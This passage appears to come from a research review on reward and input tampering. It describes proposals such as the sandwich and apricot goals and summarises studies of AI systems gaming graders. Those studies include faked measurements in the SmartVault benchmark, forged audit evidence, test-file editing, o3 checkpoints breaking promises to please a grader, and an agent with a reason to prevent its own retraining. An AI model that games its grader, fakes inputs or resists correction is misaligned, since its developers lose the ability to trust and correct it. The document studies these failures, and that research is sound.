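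Everitt and colleagues distinguish two problems. In reward-function tampering, the agent changes the program that calculates its reward. One remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by installing one that gives higher rewards. In input tampering, the program stays the same but receives false information. For example, a self-driving car might exploit a bug in its GPS receiver so that it appears to have reached its destination. The delusion box is another example of input tampering. Hibbard's remedy, which Everitt and colleagues describe as calculating reward from the agent's beliefs, also addresses input tampering.

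Their analysis shows that this remedy creates a new target, the predictive model that produces the beliefs. Suppose one version of the model encodes "90% likely to be state 1" as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained version encodes the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour, even though the world had not changed. An agent that anticipates this may have a reason to prevent its own retraining. Everitt and colleagues show that designers can avoid this by building an agent that plans as if its present model will stay in use. The agent then has no incentive to influence the model, provided the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

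Even then, the reward function has to interpret the beliefs correctly, and the beliefs have to cover the task. Representing the task helps a model predict observations only if some possible future observation would reveal progress on it. In their example, an agent collects diamonds on a grid and can stick up to four pictures of diamonds over its camera view. Trying to add a fifth removes them all. Because the view can clear again, keeping track of the real diamonds helps the model predict what the camera will show. It would not help if a delusion box were good enough that the view never cleared.

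### The sandwich proposal

Taylor and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with their candidate utility function. They start with a system that has learned a world model with a very large set of possible states. A person puts a sandwich in the room while the system watches, and the designers record which state the system thinks the world is in. They call this goal state G. A feature map φ then compresses every state S into a short list of numbers, and utility measures how close a state's list is to that of G:

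U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖

The bars stand for distance, so the best possible score is 0. Nobody has to describe a sandwich in the model's own terms, which removes some of the work Hibbard's method requires. Whether this works depends on φ, which has to represent all sandwiches as similar and all fakes as different from them.

The goal definition can be tested on three states. In state A, the system has put a real sandwich in the room. In state B, it has put a printed picture in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and has tricked the human into pressing the button. In state C, it has unplugged the camera and scale and connected itself to a delusion box.

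A and B produce the same observations now but different ones later. Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest choosing φ so that a simple function of φ(S) predicts future observations well, whatever the system does next. In the invented numbers below, φ lists the probability that the system would see a sandwich after each of three actions.

| State | Leave the camera alone | Move the camera | Turn the object over | U |
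|---|---|---|---|---|
| G: the person's sandwich | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A: the system's sandwich, which may fall apart | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | −0.10 |
| B: picture and rock | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | −1.35 |
| C: delusion box | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Moving the camera reveals that the picture isn't a real sandwich, so B scores far below A. C scores as well as G, because the system can program the box to show a perfect sandwich from every angle. The displayed sandwich even scores higher than the real one, which is slightly fragile. Taylor and colleagues see no clear reason for the system to build a whole virtual world when making a sandwich is easier, but they think it is more likely to do so when the task is very hard.

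The suggested repair takes into account how the system got into the box. Just before state C, the system can still back out and see an empty table. Its feature list might then be (0, 0, 0), which is 1.73 away from φ(G). For φ(C) to equal φ(G), the features would have to jump by 1.73 in one step. The designers could forbid such jumps by requiring "slow" features, which change only a little from one moment to the next. With a limit of 0.3 per step, φ(C) has to stay at least 1.43 away from φ(G), so C scores −1.43 at best and the real sandwich scores higher.

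Taylor and colleagues don't discuss a system that enters the box gradually, but such a system seems to defeat the limit. Suppose the box takes control over six steps, and the chance of backing out falls by a sixth with each step. The predictions rise from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) in steps of about 0.29, so every step is within the limit and C again scores 0. A stricter limit would only make the process longer. It would also slow the features down when the system makes a real sandwich, since that too starts with an empty table. Any limit that lets a real sandwich reach the top score in some number of steps also lets a delusion box do so in the same number.

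A better version might permanently record that the system unplugged its camera. Taylor and colleagues say that considering the past as well as the future may be necessary. But inside a perfect box, the record doesn't help predict future observations, so training φ on those observations doesn't reward keeping it. The designers would need a different training target, which the proposal doesn't supply.

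### Finding the right variable

Two more recent proposals try to identify which parts of a world model people care about. Q Home posted one of them, *Half-baked idea*, in 2025. In it, an AI watches a room full of animals through a camera and should care about the animals, not their images. The images have measurable properties, such as continuous movement and certain sizes and relative speeds. Looking for a world model that contains objects with these properties isn't enough, because the moving shapes on the camera's screen also have them. Q Home argues that the world contains many more such objects than ever appear on camera, so the AI should choose the model with the most of them, under a limit on complexity that stops it from inventing objects to raise the count.

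Q Home argues that this should work because people mostly care about things they can handle in ordinary life, and these things behave in simple, recognisable ways. In a video game where everything is made of small balls, a player can push a box around much more easily than control one particular ball, so the AI should pick out boxes.

The main objection in the comments is that the chosen properties may also fit atoms, quantum fields or individual cells, and that whoever writes the list must do the hard work of ruling these out. Q Home replies that people can't easily interact with such things. That helps with atoms, but not with a plastic strawberry, which moves continuously, has the right size and is as easy to pick up as a real one. Counting objects may get the AI from the image to something on the pedestal without identifying which thing the teacher meant.

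Yoshua Bengio names the variables in ordinary language. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded, is developing Scientist AI, a system that estimates probabilities and has no goals of its own. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), Bengio describes a pipeline that rewrites training text so that every statement in it is true. If someone wrote X and X may be false, the pipeline records "someone wrote X". It keeps the plain form "X is true" for things like proven theorems. Users can then ask questions in the plain form to get the system's own estimate rather than a prediction of what a person would say.

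Plain facts are rare outside mathematics and science, so the system might never learn to use the plain form elsewhere. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule for this. Whenever the system explains why somebody asserted X, it must include "X is true" among the possible causes and estimate its probability. In the strawberry example, the button press becomes a record of what User2 reported, and "there is a strawberry on the pedestal" becomes a latent variable that may explain the report. A designer could then attach a goal to that sentence, which would supply the description Hibbard's method needs.

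The design's weak point is that the sentence may not keep its meaning. "A careful person would believe there is a strawberry" also explains both User2's report and the mistakes. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour the ordinary meaning, because one fact can compactly explain measurements, paraphrases and reports from many sources, while a distorted meaning would take longer to describe and fit the rest of the data badly. They present this as an assumption to test, and they haven't yet specified a complete algorithm for rewriting the text. They also acknowledge that the design doesn't fully solve ELK, since the system may hold beliefs it can't put into words.

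When an audience member asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio answered that a latent variable's meaning might drift. He suggested checking the variables against a normal language model's interpretation of them. This would catch a variable that had drifted into nonsense, but would be much less likely to catch one that had come to mean "what people would say", because a normal language model learned its meanings from what people say.

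## Experiments on whether systems pursue the cause or the signal

An AI might fail to put a strawberry on the pedestal because it can't tell a strawberry from an image of one, or because it knows the difference but pursues something else. Language models can now largely make this distinction for everyday objects. A current model will readily explain that taping a photograph over the camera lens doesn't count as putting a strawberry on the pedestal.

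In October 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this kind of ability undercuts an older worry at MIRI. Barnett read MIRI's earlier writing as claiming it would be very hard to specify, in a form designers could use, which outcomes people value. GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people, so that part of the problem looked much easier than MIRI had suggested. Barnett did not claim that MIRI had expected AIs to stay ignorant of human values, or that alignment was solved.

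Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares replied that knowing a concept is different from pursuing it. A con artist, for example, understands honesty without being honest. They had always expected a capable AI to learn what people want, and thought the difficulty would be getting it to want the same things.

Barnett's point has some force for strawberries. Hibbard's method needed a description that would match the right variable in the agent's world model, and a language model could help to supply one. But if designers make the language model's judgement the goal, they have only added another grader, which a good enough plastic strawberry will fool. The 2016 statement of the problem also lists the two abilities as separate conditions. Condition (b) requires a machine that can learn the concept, and its answers to questions are evidence about that. Condition (e) requires a machine that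 still pursues the concept when it could spoof its senses, which only its behaviour can settle.

### Training an agent not to tamper

Arbital's page on environmental goals proposed a behavioural experiment that builds on the apricot problem. The designers repeatedly widen the agent's range of action, each time opening an easier way to get the reward R without affecting E₁, the real apricot on the plate. The first few times, the agent also receives a signal Q, which means "that was a fake way of obtaining R". The designers then change the algorithm, switch Q off and keep widening the range. They hope the agent has learned a general lesson and will use its new abilities to produce more apricots.

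For example, the first widening might let the robot arm hit the button, and the second might let it put a plastic apricot on the plate. Q flags both. After the designers switch Q off, a third widening lets the arm rewire the button. An agent that has learned to avoid only the two flagged tricks will rewire it. An agent that has learned to avoid interference in general won't, but neither will an agent that wants apricots, so the experiment doesn't distinguish these two.

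Yudkowsky doubted the approach because it might only train the agent to avoid interference it causes itself, without directing its goals towards anything in the environment. In his example, a stranger tapes the button down, so rewards arrive whatever the agent does. An agent that only avoids tampering itself then has no further reason to make apricots, while an agent that wants apricots keeps making them. He was more hopeful that an algorithm designed to identify the causes of sense data would pass this test. He still thought the experiment worth trying, because researchers could come close to building it with the tools of 2016, and in the best case the agent would learn to identify causes in order to solve its training problem.

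Nobody had run the experiment when Yudkowsky wrote this, and it is unclear whether anybody has since. The design would meet most of the five conditions, because the agent acts, can fake its input, and is tested on whether it does. It might not meet condition (a), because an ordinary reinforcement learner may have no causal model that includes an apricot.

### Detecting a faked measurement

Other researchers have studied whether designers can access a model's knowledge of the cause. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turned the SmartVault into short Python programs. Each program starts with a vault, a list that contains one Diamond object. A "protector" then performs one to four actions and a "robber" performs three to five. At the end, three lines of code measure the greatest shine and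 the greatest hardness in the vault and check whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond".

In one program, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond, rewrites the function that reports shine to always return the right number, and rewrites the printed description. The robber then takes the diamond. All three measurements are positive although the diamond is gone, so this program is a "fake positive".

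The training data come in two sets. The trusted set contains 5,000 programs built from 29 simple templates that never cause tampering, so the measurements are always right. The untrusted set contains 20,000 programs that can also use 76 harder templates. Of these programs, 10% are fake positives and 40% are real positives, but the learner gets no labels that tell them apart. Roger and colleagues first train a language model to predict the measurements, including the faked ones. The task is then to turn it into a classifier that recognises whether the diamond is really there.

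A classifier's score is the probability that it rates a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5. The score of a model trained on the true labels serves as the upper bound. Learning to predict the measurements more accurately isn't enough to distinguish real positives from fake ones, because both have the same measurements.

One method uses failed tampering. If the shine and the description are positive but the hardness isn't, something has probably interfered with at least one of them. The method trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to recognise these inconsistent cases. Roger and colleagues hoped the probe would also react to successful tampering.

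On the diamond programs, this method and three others beat the simple baselines. It is less clear how close they came to the ceiling. Roger and colleagues write in their discussion that none of the four comes close, but in their summary of the datasets that all four do.

The methods did worse on other tasks. One dataset consists of stories in which an AI has a profit target and sometimes forges evidence for the auditor, for instance by faking the bank's website. The best method scored far below the ceiling, which was nearly perfect, and some methods that learned from the trusted set rated fakes above real successes. In another dataset, the classifier has to recognise functions that pass all their tests but are wrong. This task is the closest to ordinary programming work, and simple baselines did better on it than the specialised methods. The models also predicted the test results poorly,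 which limited every method.

The diamond results show that a model trained to predict faked readings can contain usable information about the actual situation, and that designers can extract some of it without true labels. The model had only 350 million parameters, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models represent.

The benchmark concerns only conditions (a) and (b). The classifier pursues no goal, so (c) is unmet, and the researchers wrote all the tampering, so (d) and (e) don't arise. If designers used such a detector to reward an agent, the agent would have a reason to look for tampering that the detector misses.

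### Earning reward without tracking the state

A separate question is whether an agent that learns from reward comes to represent the cause at all. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, trained small networks to steer hidden automata. An automaton is a machine with a few states and a rule that determines its next state from its current state and the symbol it receives. At each step, the agent chooses the symbol with probability ½; otherwise, the environment picks one at random. The agent sees every symbol but never the state, and it gets a reward of 1 if the automaton finishes in an "accepting" state.

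In one of the simplest tasks, the automaton accepts if the number of 1s so far is even. An agent that keeps track can guarantee success whenever it controls the last symbol, and otherwise succeeds half the time. Its best possible success rate is therefore:

½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75

Allchin reports reward as a fraction of the best possible reward. Random play succeeds half the time, which is 0.67 on this scale. A separate probe predicts the automaton's true state from the network, and its score is how much it outperforms always guessing the most common state.

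With a weak learning algorithm, agents scored 0.66 on this task, no better than random play, and the probe found almost nothing. Five times as much training didn't help. On a task that requires counting in threes, the same extra training raised the reward from 0.51 to 0.95 and the probe's lead from 2 percentage points to 34. The lead was 36 points for an agent also trained directly to predict the hidden state, so the agent trained on reward alone had learned nearly as much about that state. The gap between the two kinds of training widened on larger tasks. On a counter with 11 states, agents trained on reward alone learned only about a third as much about the state as agents with the direct training, even with a stronger algorithm.

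Allchin also found a warning sign that designers could check for before training. The sign is a permutation automaton, in which no symbol sends two different states to the same next state. An agent that loses track of the state therefore can't use a symbol to return the machine to a known one. Allchin tested 103 permutation automata, and the trained agent failed the state probe on 86 of them. Most of these agents also earned little reward. High reward without knowledge of the state was rare, and it did not happen in a small trial with language models.

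This is mildly reassuring about one failure, in which an agent succeeds through a shortcut and never learns about the cause. Yudkowsky worried mostly about another, in which the agent knows the true state and uses that knowledge to get the reward some other way. Allchin's agents acted on the automaton, which meets condition (c), and those that passed the probe had at least part of the model that (a) requires. But they had no other way to get the reward, because they couldn't alter it or the symbols they saw, so (d) is unmet. Reward always matched the accepting state, so the experiment also can't show which of the two an agent would choose under (b) and (e).

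The probe's lead grew when agents had better observations. On a five-state counter, the lead was 14 points when agents learned only from reward. Allchin then added a symbol at each step that revealed the true state a tenth of the time and was otherwise noise. The lead rose to 38 points, and to 47 when the agents also had to predict the symbol. This fits Demski's suggestion that a system should first learn its model of the world by prediction and get its goal afterwards.

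### When the grader and the developer disagree

If a grader always rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader and a model that follows the developers behave identically. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart by changing what a model believed about its grader. The study was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research.

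Stating the grader's preference in a prompt is unreliable, because the model may disbelieve it or recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues instead trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that presented the preference as a fact. They made two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, the grader G prefers some feature f and another party D, such as the developer, prefers its opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. If R is the rate at which a copy's output has feature f, then:

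grader gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always sides with the grader, −100 for one that always sides with D, and 0 for one that ignores both.

The documents include an opposing party because models tend to assume that different parties agree. In an early trial, Højmark and colleagues took a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and gave it documents in which EU law required a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. If the documents include only one party, a model that writes what the grader likes may simply think that users like it too.

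They first used harmless features, such as single or double quotation marks in code. They applied the method to four checkpoints (copies of a model saved at successive stages of training) from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour was larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one, while the gaps between other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was large on some evaluations and uncertain on others.

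In a second test, on honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but can't finish its coding task without it. Here f is breaking the promise in order to finish the task.

| o3 checkpoint | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished | Grader gap |
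|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The early checkpoint wasn't more honest before it read the documents, when it broke the promise much more than 40% of the time. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents' talk of honesty made both copies more honest. The effect of the belief about the grader grew between the checkpoints. The late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so a developer who tested it under that belief would have seen a mostly honest model.

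Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. It had learned to edit the files containing the tests its code was supposed to pass. On a choice between two ways of building a list in Python, the average grader gap was 33 points in the original model and 86 in the cheating one. In a second model, Kimi K2.5, similar training raised the gap only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the training seems to have taught a broader tendency than test editing alone.

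To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three more models, each to please a known party. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. But on the other three evaluations, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's existing tendency to favour the grader.

Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other aim. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), their shorter account, gives the example of a late o3 checkpoint that is asked for a random odd number. Stray metadata reveals a grader that rewards even ones, and the model returns 4. Such a model is following another party's judgement, which is part of the world, so its goal is not quite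 sensory. It more closely resembles Yudkowsky's "whatever makes User2 press the button" than a desire for certain pixels. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues allowed for an agent of this kind but did not establish how likely it was. The o3 results show the tendency growing in a real training run.

The models plausibly meet conditions (a) to (c). They can represent graders, users and developers as separate parties, and they act in coding environments. Condition (d) is mostly unmet, since breaking a promise doesn't fake any input, and there is nothing to fake in the tests of coding style. The late checkpoint still fails a milder version of (e), because it sided with the grader against its developers without needing to fake anything.

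The evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run. vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, but did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 4 December 2026). Højmark and colleagues had to make many adjustments to their documents and training before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could come from a poor set-up. The Olmo result is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't seek reward. The possibility of a poor set-up also makes the general claim hard to refute, because a defender can use it to explain any null result.

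### More varied training

The usual remedy for a wrongly learned goal is more varied training. In one example, an agent received rewards for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right. Designers can separate collecting the coin from running to the right by varying the coin's position. But every training environment has a grader, so this variation doesn't separate doing the task from getting a high grade.

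More varied training might make reward-seeking more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make some traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis.

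For example, suppose a system trains for 10,000 episodes in one environment. A trick that works only there can earn reward up to 10,000 times. If the episodes are spread evenly over 1,000 environments, each local trick can earn reward at most 10 times, but reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader wants, can still earn it in all 10,000 episodes. Reward-seeking can therefore become dominant even if it starts out rare. In the toy model, the boundary between the cases where reward-seeking dominates and those where local tricks do is roughly a straight line when the starting probability of reward-seeking and the variety of training are both plotted on logarithmic scales. This means that each tenfold drop in the starting probability can be offset by multiplying the variety by a roughly fixed factor.

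This argument compares reward-seeking with local tricks, but doing what the user asked also works everywhere. Reward-seeking can beat honest work only if some graders reward something other than the task, as Redwood's did when they accepted code that had edited its own tests. Varying the graders as well, for example by taking some labels from User1, could still teach the model to please the best-informed grader, which is the weakness Christiano and colleagues found in the SmartVault.
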